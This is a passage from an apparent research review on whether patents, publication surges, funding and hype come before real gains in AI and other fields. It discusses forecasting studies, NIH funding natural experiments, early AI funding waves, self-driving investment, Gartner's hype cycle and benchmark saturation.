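| Multi-task learning (solving several problems with one model) | 0.86 | 2.4 |
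| Logic programming | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Meta-learning | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| *Applications* | | |
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| Dialogue | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Knowledge representation (encoding facts in a form computers can use) | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Robotics | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | 1.6 |

The estimated rates of improvement again had no correlation with the number of patents. The study identifies rule-based learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning and knowledge representation as important for AI's future. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had a below-average rate, which the study presents as its most striking result. It also warns that deep learning's demand for computing power could become a bottleneck.

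Six years after the data end, the forecast looks good for applications but poor for methods. Text generation, which has improved enormously, came first in a ranking based on patents granted at least two years before ChatGPT's release. However, the study appeared only in 2024, after ChatGPT had clearly succeeded, so nobody had published this forecast in advance. The systems behind the improvement are deep networks, a method the ranking put below average. Rule-based machine learning remains a specialty. The forecast was partly right about multi-task learning, since one language model now handles many tasks, though mostly through general training on huge amounts of text. The same large models have removed much of the need for meta-learning.

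Direct measurements also suggest that the patent estimates for deep learning's main uses were too low. Erdil and colleagues estimated that efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, which corresponds to a $k$ of 0.92, about twice the patent estimate. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold, equivalent to 0.94 a year, although faster chips contributed to the fall. Neither is a perfect check, since efficiency is only one part of performance.

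Patents are a particularly weak record of machine learning. Rezazadegan and colleagues note that nobody patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and that companies such as Meta and Google give away much of their software. The patent classification may also have made deep learning look worse, because patents on its most successful uses also count towards language or vision.

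The estimate for text generation is also outside the formula's range, at three times the rate of the fastest of the 30 technologies behind the formula, which improved at 0.65 a year. Even within the range, individual estimates can be far off. In Triulzi and Magee's table, nine of the 30 miss the measured rate by more than a factor of two. Electronic computing, the technology on the list most closely related to AI, has an estimated rate of 1.02 and a measured rate of 0.33.

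Rezazadegan and colleagues go further and conclude that extra spending does not speed up a technology that improves slowly. Their evidence shows that heavily patented technologies do not reliably improve fast, but it can't support this further conclusion because it includes no case in which spending on a slow technology rose and performance did not respond.

### Forecasting the growth of attention

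A second group of forecasters predicts attention itself. They usually work with research clusters, groups of papers linked by citations and treated as one topic. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) divided tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 clusters and tried to predict which would surge within three years.

A cluster counts as surging if its share of all the world's papers rises by more than 8% a year from its previous peak to the target year. Using the share corrects for the general growth of publishing. A cluster that is at its peak when the forecast is made must increase its share by 26% in three years. One that peaked two years earlier must end up 47% above its old peak, so merely recovering from a slump doesn't count.

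Their score combines four indicators:

- how recently the cluster's share peaked
- how new its papers are
- whether its authors have begun to cite newer work
- how many of its papers are in the top 250 journals

The first two receive most of the weight, so the method mainly detects momentum. Among clusters with at least 20 papers, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 later surged, compared with 7% of those one year past their peak and 0.6% of those three years past it.

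In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters surged after 2014, a base rate of 5.3%. Of the clusters the method flagged, 42.9% surged, about eight times the base rate. It flagged 64.5% of all the clusters that surged. Eight of its ten most confident forecasts came true, including those for software-defined networks and the internet of things. The two that failed were for household appliance monitoring and energy efficiency in mobile phone networks.

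These results somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts would be in practice. Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that really surged, but a forecaster could not know that number in advance. They also fitted the weights on forecasts for 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 test reuses some of the same data. This reuse is probably a minor problem, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 observations.

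*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a larger and messier collection of papers, which included Chinese-language journals. It predicted that 161 of 600 AI clusters would surge between May 2020 and May 2023, including interpretable machine learning, image-generating networks and soft robotics. That is 27% of AI clusters, compared with 3.6% of clusters in all fields. Much of the forecast was therefore that AI would grow, which is little help in choosing between its subfields.

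To test the method on past data, they used the critical success index, a measure from weather forecasting:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The index averaged 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters, where individual runs ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If the number of clusters flagged equals the number that surge, an index of 0.17 means that about 29% of flagged clusters surge.

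The method did worse in use. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the forecasts in an online map of research, reports that the old model's precision over time was only about 10%. In the data that ETO used to build a replacement, just under 9% of clusters surged. If that base rate also applied to the old forecasts, a flagged cluster was barely more likely to surge than one picked at random. However, ETO doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same years, and if the base rate for the old forecasts was 3% or 4%, a precision of 10% would still be useful.

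ETO's replacement is a neural network that predicts whether a cluster will surge over the next three years. It uses 141 features of each cluster, such as its publication history, its age, the share of preprints and the number of countries collaborating. Because surges are rare, a network could be right more than nine times in ten by always predicting no surge. ETO prevented this by repeating the surging clusters in the training data until the two classes were balanced.

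ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the old model, but it measured them with an easier test than a real forecast. It trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, using forecasts from 2015 to 2022 for both groups, so the test covered years the network had already seen. If topics with many preprints surged after 2020 because of a general boom in AI, the network could have learned this from the training clusters and applied it correctly to the test clusters. A network forecasting 2026–2028 can't train on data from those years. The old model fell from a respectable score on past data to 10% in use, which is a reason to wait for the new model's results from later years.

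Other researchers predict links between concepts. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers and linked any two that appeared together in a title or abstract. Ten methods then ranked unlinked pairs by how likely they were to become linked within one, three or five years.

The best AUC was about 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that later links up ranks above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers, the AUC exceeded 0.995.

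A method can get such a score and still have low precision, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs linked up. Suppose 2% of 10 million pairs link up. A method with an AUC near 0.93 might catch 85% of them, or 170,000, while wrongly flagging 15% of the others, or 1.47 million. Only about 10% of the flagged pairs would then link up, which is five times the base rate. Some of the links also involve no new idea, because the list of concepts includes phrases such as "real world" and "experimental result", which are among the most connected.

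*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) predicts which pairs of concepts will attract many citations. Its network was trained on 2016 data and reached an AUC of 0.948 on 2019 data, so unlike ETO's, it was tested on a later year. But it still predicts attention, and none of these forecasts measures whether a method worked better afterwards.

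When research ideas are forecast in words, a broad prediction, such as that researchers will make language models more reliable, is hard to get wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature on 52 topics up to a cutoff date and compared the models' predicted ideas with later papers. Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1 but also made broader predictions, and Li, Tang and colleagues could not determine how much of the advantage came from that breadth.

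### The contrary evidence from medicine

The best evidence that growing attention precedes practical success comes from drug development. Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, studied 99 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2017. For each year back to 1980, they rebuilt research clusters using only the citations that existed at the time. They traced the clusters that led to the clinical trials the FDA relied on.

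The five most useful predictors included recent growth (the share of a cluster's papers from the last year or two) and the shares of clinical papers, research on humans and original research. A higher share of original research counted against a cluster, because promising topics had more reviews and editorials. The model flagged about 80% of the drugs' clusters before approval and 65% at least eight years before. For 29 drugs with a suitable mid-stage trial, it flagged the cluster before that trial began in 86% of cases.

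The headline score is an F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If 1% of clusters succeed, a model that flags every cluster has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.01 and its F1 is about 0.02.

Arabi and Hutchins calculated the 0.84 on balanced samples, with equal numbers of successful and other clusters, which makes precision look much better than it would be in practice. Suppose a model with precision and recall of 0.84 faces 100 successful clusters and 100 others. It flags 84 of the successes and 16 of the others. If it instead faced 10,000 clusters, of which 100 succeed, the same error rates would lead it to flag 84 successes and 1,584 others. Precision would fall to 5% and F1 to about 0.10.

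They give their results for the full set of clusters in a supplement, and argue that some apparent false positives are successes missing from their list of approvals. To test this, they scored ten best-selling drugs from outside the list, and eight passed the threshold before approval. This is good evidence that the model finds successes beyond its training data, but it doesn't show how many flagged topics lead nowhere, which determines precision. They also cite a list of only 43 top clusters for 2025, out of tens of thousands, as a sign that the model is selective. But they kept just one cluster for each disease term, so the number above the threshold may be much larger.

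The lead times also need a comparison, because a cluster that the model scores every year has many chances to cross the threshold. Arabi and Hutchins show that random clusters score much lower on average, but the fairest comparison for the 80% would be the share of random clusters that the model flags at least once over an equally long period.

Other checks are more reassuring. Clusters on the same disease, in the same year and of similar size scored 0.31 lower on average on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model isn't just picking out fashionable diseases. It also flagged the topics of 81 out of 99 approved drugs and 13 out of 21 that later failed. Arabi and Hutchins report no significant difference (p = 0.55), but the counts give a p of about 0.08, so the model may have flagged successful drugs somewhat more often. They conclude that it recognises promising topics rather than successful drugs.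 For example, the cancer drug iniparib failed, while olaparib and niraparib, from the same class, succeeded.

Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, found a related signal in co-citations, the papers that other authors cite together. This signal identified topics up to 12 years before a breakthrough. The breakthroughs are of the kind that win Nobel Prizes or Lasker Awards, so the outcome depends on what scientists later recognise as important. A popular topic may have an advantage in gaining that recognition that is unrelated to its results.

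These studies show that attention can come before success, which the patent evidence could not show, but they don't establish that attention causes it. Drug development produces papers at each stage, so the papers and the approval may both follow from a company's decision to pursue a drug. *The impact of external innovation on new drug approvals* (2021) found that most papers on a drug appeared within ten years of its approval. The early flags in Arabi and Hutchins's data make it unlikely that later trials explain all of the growth, but laboratory work and first safety trials could still explain some of it.

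Attention may also determine which discoveries researchers make. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) tried to predict new uses for about 4,000 existing drugs from literature up to 2001. A model that accounted for where experts were working predicted discoveries over the following 18 years with 43% higher precision than one that used only the content of the research. The method worked best where earlier papers mentioned the relevant drugs often. Researchers tend to make discoveries close to their existing work, so knowing what they work on helps to predict their findings, even if equally good drugs exist in areas nobody is studying.

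### Which features of medicine carry over to machine learning

Informed researchers may move towards a promising topic before the public evidence is clear, and there is no obvious reason this would happen only in medicine. The matching also transfers well to machine learning, because comparing clusters on the same disease resembles comparing different methods for the same task.

The first flag most often came ten years before a drug's approval, because testing a drug in people takes years. That long delay does not apply to machine learning, where a researcher can test an idea on a benchmark in days and publish within weeks. Only five years separated AlexNet from the Transformer. A signal that requires two years of rising publication may therefore appear after the main result, and the rise in publication may be a response to that result.

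The outcomes also differ. The FDA approves drugs based on trials, and publishing more papers about a drug doesn't make it effective. In machine learning, the papers in the surge usually also report the benchmark records. A fair equivalent would need an outcome that researchers can't produce just by making more attempts, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

The most important difference for a forecaster may be between predicting progress on a topic and predicting which method will produce it. Arabi and Hutchins could predict that a disease would get a new treatment, but not which drug it would be. The patent forecast for AI was similarly right about text generation but wrong about the method that would deliver it. A drug company can respond to a promising topic by testing several compounds. But a funder choosing between two machine learning methods for the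 same task needs to know which one will work, and growth in attention to the task doesn't show that.

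## Whether funding surges and hype come before gains

Funding a research area also changes its chances of progress, because the money pays for experiments that might not otherwise happen. To measure this effect, economists look for cases where an area received extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

### When extra funding arrives by accident

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such cases at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientific committees score and rank grant applications. Each NIH institute, which usually covers a disease or a body system, must fund its applications in rank order until its budget runs out. The last score funded is called the payline. Applications just above and just below the payline are nearly equal in quality, so which ones get funded is largely luck.

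The study grouped grants by disease, scientific approach and year. Suppose researchers studying cell signalling in cancer have ten applications close to the payline. If luck alone decided, about five would get money. If seven do, the area has a windfall of two grants. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to estimate the effect of total funding, and found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents, net of any company research that the public money displaced.

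They got similar results from ordinary differences in funding after controlling for trends in each disease and each science. So in this setting, the tendency to fund promising areas did not greatly distort the simpler comparison.

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. They matched the wording of the department's calls for proposals to patent classes, according to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which describes an earlier version of the work. Some states add matching money to the federal grant, so firms there receive more than similar firms in other states, regardless of the merits of their technology. Using these differences helped correct for the possibility that the department had chosen technologies in which patenting was already rising. Myers and Lanahan found that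 for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors who benefited from the work produced three more.

Both studies show that funding increases inventive activity, but they measure that activity in patents, and Benson and Magee found no significant relation between a technology's patent count and how fast it improved. The NIH windfalls were also small changes in established areas, so each extra grant may have produced more than it would in a field where the budget doubles in two years and many newcomers enter.

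The benefits also extend beyond the funded area. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, and many of the energy spillovers were in technologies quite different from the funded ones. If machine learning works the same way, a surge of money into one subfield will produce some of its progress in others, and a test that compares each subfield's funding with its own later gains will understate the funding's effect.

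### Four early funding waves in AI

The early history of AI has no comparable natural experiment, but it does have several large bets with known results.

| Wave | Money | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1954–1966 | About $20 million of federal funds | Slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators |
| British AI research, to 1973 | Research-council grants to a few universities | Far below what researchers had promised |
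| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | About ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) | Working parallel computers that found few buyers |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Better computers and speech recognition, but most military goals missed |

The translation wave began with an impressive demonstration in January 1954, when a program from IBM and Georgetown University translated some 60 Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The team had chosen sentences that suited the program, and the method did not extend to ordinary text. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the US National Academy of Sciences, saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and federal support collapsed.

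In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill argued that programs able to solve toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows explosively. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 sequences after five steps and 10 billion after ten. The council then cut its support for the research at most universities.

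Funding returned in the 1980s for a different reason. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build computers for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them. The American initiative and Britain's £350 million Alvey programme were partly responses to the Japanese one. Because governments were reacting more to a rival's spending than to a new technical result, the surges in the three countries are closer to one signal than to three independent ones.

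The Japanese engineers built machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that special hardware lost its advantage. The American programme aimed to build a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. By 1987 its vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour, which was real progress but far short of being able to cross a battlefield.

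All four waves therefore ended without reaching their main goals. But historians remember these programmes for their disappointments, and histories of AI's "winters" leave out funding that produced results without attracting much attention. These four cases therefore don't show that funding surges never come before gains.

Whether a funding surge seems to predict progress also depends on how long one waits. Machine translation and self-driving cars both work today, so a forecaster who named those topics early was eventually right. But the methods that made them work were mostly not the ones that had received the funding. One exception is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, in a vehicle programme that Strategic Computing helped fund.

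### Neural networks before and after 2012

Neural networks made their largest gains after a period of little support. Interest in them first faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple networks. It revived in 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, and faded again in the 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

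Eight years later, Hinton and two students built AlexNet, which misclassified 15.3% of the images in a major recognition contest, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. They trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. Google bought their three-person company in 2013 for $44 million.

A forecaster who ranked AI methods by funding in 2010 would have missed AlexNet's breakthrough. However, the breakthrough cost more than its direct budget. Gamers had paid for the development of the graphics chips, and other researchers had assembled the million or so labelled photographs that AlexNet used. Spending in neighbouring fields helped make the breakthrough possible, much as the energy grants led to patents in technologies they had not targeted.

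Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, shows that corporate investment in AI, including takeovers and share offerings, later grew from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $581.7 billion in 2025. But it fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, from $360.7 billion to $201 billion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared during that decline, so an analyst who used total investment as a leading indicator would have expected a slowdown just as language models made one of their largest advances. The sharp rise in interest rates in those years is a likelier cause of the decline than any technical disappointment.

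The report's breakdown by area covers only private investment, which reached $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest category, at $143.2 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Data management received $31.6 billion, medicine and healthcare $11.8 billion, and robotics $7.8 billion. Stanford HAI interprets the pattern as investment following the infrastructure needs of increasingly capable systems, which would mean that gains in capability came before the funding.

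But funding also pays for the next gains. OpenAI's reported spending on computing rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and about half of the 2025 total went to research and development. Success with one model attracts money for the next, so we can't tell from yearly totals how much funding drives gains and how much it follows them.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a better modern test because investors committed large sums years before anyone could buy a driverless ride. The sums below come from different counts, so they are better evidence of when investors committed money than of how investment changed over time.

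| Period | Investment | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | About $80 billion in disclosed deals, including takeovers of suppliers | None open to the public |
| 2018–2019 | $7.7 billion in startups | Small trials |
| 2020–2021 | More than $5 billion from outside investors for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company | Waymo opens to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2022–2024 | $5.6 billion more for Waymo, while two large rivals lose their funding | Waymo expands to San Francisco and Los Angeles |
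| 2025 | $7.9 billion in private investment | Waymo adds Austin and Atlanta |
| 2026 | $16 billion for Waymo | Waymo operates in 14 cities |

The $80 billion is a Brookings Institution estimate for August 2014 to June 2017. That money came at least three years before the first public driverless service and about a decade before such service was widespread. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with Waymo service in September, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

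Large commercial investments in driverless vehicles came after the first technical success but before there was a product. In 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, covered only 12 kilometres. In 2005, five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre course. Google began its project in 2009, and the large commercial investments followed several years later. Investors were responding to evidence that the basic task was possible, and their money paid for the long work of making it reliable.

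The funding surge was a poor guide to which companies would succeed. Ford and Volkswagen committed $3.6 billion to Argo AI, which closed in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Although the subfield eventually succeeded, someone who invested in a randomly chosen well-funded company in 2017 would probably have lost the money.

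Yearly funding for self-driving companies later rose in dollars but fell as a share of AI investment, so whether attention grew depends on the measure. The 2019 edition of the AI Index reported that these companies received $7.7 billion from January 2018 to autumn 2019, or 9.9% of startup investment in AI. In 2025 they received $7.9 billion, only 2.3% of private AI investment. The share fell by about three-quarters, mainly because language models attracted so much money. Judged by share alone, interest would have seemed to be collapsing while driverless service was expanding.

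Rides are an imperfect measure of technical progress too. According to a United Nations University summary of the 2026 AI Index, self-driving vehicles remain limited to favourable conditions and rely on remote human backup. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, which bears on whether the business is profitable. Still, the service has moved well past trials. In October 2026, Waymo opened it to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026).

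### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known theory of how hype relates to progress comes from Gartner, a research and advisory company. Its "hype cycle" is a curve of expectations over time, with five phases. A breakthrough or demonstration triggers publicity, and expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations". They then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" as early projects fail, and recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where mainstream use begins. Every year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on the curve.

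The technology writer David Gerard traces the idea to an informal observation in a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who noted that publicity for a technology peaks well before it becomes useful. Fosdick did not assume that a technology would recover after the peak. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, adapted Fosdick's graph in 1995. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) present it as a way to separate hype from reality, and warn companies against investing in a technology just because it is hyped.

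Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, checked the hype curve against the charts for 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the phases in roughly the expected order. More than 50 appeared for one year and never again. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a peak in publicity to predict disappointment followed by real gains, or on the trough as the time to invest. Mullany attributes the curve's appeal partly to survivor bias, since people remember the technologies that recovered and forget the rest.

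The Economist reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. By that estimate, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering, so the hope of a recovery is a weak reason to invest in it.

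Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own databases for evidence of the cycle and got results that did not match Gartner's reports. They suggest keeping the idea that expectations can peak, fall and recover, without assuming that every technology follows the same curve. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in detail and found that the patterns varied a lot.

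These tests also have a weakness, because Gartner's analysts choose what to put on each chart. A technology may disappear from the charts because it failed, it became ordinary, or Gartner renamed it. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already past the peak and on the slope of enlightenment. The reviews can show that the charts don't record a regular cycle, but they are less reliable for counting failures.

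Gartner's placements of machine learning topics have a mixed record. The first chart, in 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly mature, but the technology took decades longer to mature. Machine learning joined the main chart only in 2015, three years after AlexNet, according to KDnuggets' *Gartner 2015 Hype Cycle* (2015). Autonomous cars were at the peak that year, and the next decade fitted the curve fairly well, with closures and then expansion. Gartner put deep learning at the peak in 2018, but results didn't slump as expected, and language models built on deep learning improved rapidly afterward.

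Generative AI entered a Gartner chart in 2020, as Goldman (2024) notes in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*. That was two years before ChatGPT, so the chart was early in this case. Gartner placed generative AI at the top in 2023 and close to the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Cloud AI services moved backwards between those two charts, from the slope of enlightenment to the trough, partly because generative products had changed the market.

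Technical progress didn't slow when expectations fell. In 2025 a Google system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and UNU reports that AI agents' success on a test of ordinary computer tasks had risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Gartner's curve measures buyers' satisfaction, which depends on prices, reliability and what vendors promised, so buyers can grow more disappointed even as a method improves.

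### Publicity compared with money

Publicity and money usually rise together, but they diverged in 2024. Gartner's report that June, quoted in 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, placed generative AI past its peak of hype but noted that investment in AI had reached a new high. Private investment in generative AI then more than tripled, to $170.9 billion in 2025. Technical progress did not slow as the excitement faded, so investment was the better predictor in this case.

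One case can't show that money is generally a better signal than news coverage, but it might be, because investment pays for the computing time and salaries that experiments require. Sabrina Howell tested a version of this idea in *Financing Innovation* (2017) by comparing firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a first Department of Energy grant. Winning a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%.

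Howell concluded that the award money helped by paying for prototypes, which gave investors evidence that the technology worked, and thought it unlikely that the award helped by publicizing the winners. For an AI subfield, the equivalent would be funding that pays for a decisive experiment. Investment totals don't show how much money goes to such experiments, because they combine spending on testing new methods with spending on serving existing customers. The AI Index sorts investment by industry and use, so it has no separate figure for a method such as meta-learning.

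## Activity and gains on machine learning benchmarks

Investment figures seldom distinguish between methods, but benchmark results are grouped by task, so analysts can compare how much research a task attracted with how much its scores improved.

### Record curves in vision and language

Ott and colleagues, who also devised the relative-improvement formula, made the broadest comparison. They used results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a site that collected published scores. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. To study the shape of progress, they kept only record curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves on 654 benchmarks. A clustering program sorted these by shape into 460 curves (43%) that rose steadily, 378 (35%) that rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22%)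 that stalled and then jumped. In the last two groups, which make up more than half of the curves, the early part of a curve was a poor guide to the rest.

Ott and colleagues also mapped when each computer vision task produced records and how large the gains were. They concluded that the patterns "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress". They judged this by looking at the chart and did not calculate a correlation between the number of results on a task and its later gains. Their conclusion makes a strong and obvious relation unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

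In language processing, activity did come before the large gains. Researchers set many records in question answering, sentiment analysis and two other tasks between 2014 and 2016, but the improvements stayed modest until 2018. Most of the large gains came in 2018 and 2019. The tasks that were busy in 2016 went on to improve substantially, but probably not because of the earlier work on them. The gains came on many tasks at about the same time, as general-purpose language models were spreading through the field.

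The data also have large gaps. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited one of 20 benchmark datasets and found 14 that had set a record. At that rate, all 7,595 papers in the group would include about 291 record-setting papers. Papers With Code held 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true share could be from about a fifth to three-fifths. Such gaps can change a curve's shape. If five papers in a row each raised a record by two points and the site missed the first four, the curve would show a stall followed by a ten-point jump.

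Most papers that cited a dataset in the same sample reported no results on it, so citations are a poor measure of how many people are working on a benchmark. Use is also very uneven. In computer vision, 5% of the datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. A rise in papers on a task may therefore come from a single dataset.

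Some of a dataset's popularity has little to do with how fast methods are improving. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones and found that 35% of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard, while none of the neglected ones did. Half of the popular datasets came from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. These differences could help separate cause from effect. If some datasets gained more users than otherwise similar ones because they had a leaderboard, an analyst could check whether their scores also rose faster.

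### Leaderboard submissions and the gap to human performance

Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, plotted attention against progress on tests that require a system to draw conclusions a text does not state. For tests with public leaderboards, they measured attention by the number of submissions up to October 2019, and progress by the gap between the best system and human performance. Among tests with few submissions, the gap varied widely and had no visible relation to the number of submissions. On the few tests with many submissions, the best systems had passed the human score. The two most popular tests, SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, which ask questions about a passage of text, had seen the most progress.

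This pattern does not show whether attention or progress came first, because the plot shows each test at only one point in time. Suppose two tests have each received 100 submissions, and the best system on each is three points above the human score. On one test, 90 submissions came before any system passed the human score, while on the other, 90 came afterwards from teams building on the winning method. Both tests would sit at the same point on the plot, although attention came before progress in one case and followed it in the other. An analyst would need the date of each submission to tell the two cases apart.

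Popular tests also had other advantages. Storks and colleagues point out that tests with more than 100,000 examples, including SQuAD 1.1, had the highest scores and some of the largest improvements, probably because neural networks learn better from more data. The human score on SQuAD 1.1 was unusually easy to beat because the scoring rule marked people down for leaving unnecessary words out of their answers.

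More attention can also raise scores by revealing shortcuts. In the Story Cloze Test, a system chooses the more plausible of two endings to a short story. One team reached 72.4% accuracy without reading the stories, partly because the wrong endings contained more negative words. Storks and colleagues suspect that this discovery put researchers off. At the time of their survey, nobody had submitted a result for over a year, and systems still performed far below humans. Researchers probably began to neglect the test when they learned that it was flawed, but a plot of submissions against progress would make it look as if neglect had held progress back.

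Which systems produced the gains is more informative than the number of submissions. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, learns from a large collection of general text and then needs only brief extra training for each test. By October 2019, BERT and its variants had topped most of the leaderboards that Storks and colleagues surveyed. The table below gives scores as percentages. Its earliest model, ELMo, supplied other systems with general-purpose representations of words.

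| Test | ELMo | BERT | Best listed by October 2019 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (a set of language tasks) | 70.0 | 80.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 63.4 | 80.8 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
| SWAG (choosing what happens next) | 59.1 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| HellaSWAG (a harder version of SWAG) | 33.3 | 47.3 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| CLOTH (filling gaps in a text) | 70.7 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
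| DREAM (questions about dialogues) | 59.5 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 95.5 |

HellaSWAG is the clearest case. Its designers used BERT to filter out easy questions, so BERT did badly on it. RoBERTa later scored 85.2%, 38 points higher, with the same design as BERT but better general training before any particular test. A count of papers about HellaSWAG would have missed most of the work behind that gain.

### Who sets the records

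In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the researchers and institutions behind them, to study which groups set records. The groups most likely to improve the state of the art were persistent and spanned several institutions. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, most were collaborations between American or Asian universities and technology companies such as Google and Facebook. If this is right, a few well-connected teams may set more records than a hundred newcomers working separately, which a simple count of researchers would miss.

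However, persistent groups also have more chances to set a record. If every entry had a 5% chance of setting one, a group with ten entries would have a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for an equally good group with one entry. Success may also make a group persist. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a new record as a watershed for many members of a community, which suggests that some activity is a response to gains. Because all 25 benchmarks were popular, the study can't show whether popular benchmarks improve faster than obscure ones.

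### Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best systems. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, is a typical example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best score was 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system that has not memorized the answer key can hardly score above 93%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. In this case attention to the benchmark fell because of progress, and reading the fall as a sign of stagnation in language models would have been a serious mistake.

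Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks. They compared the best score on each, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

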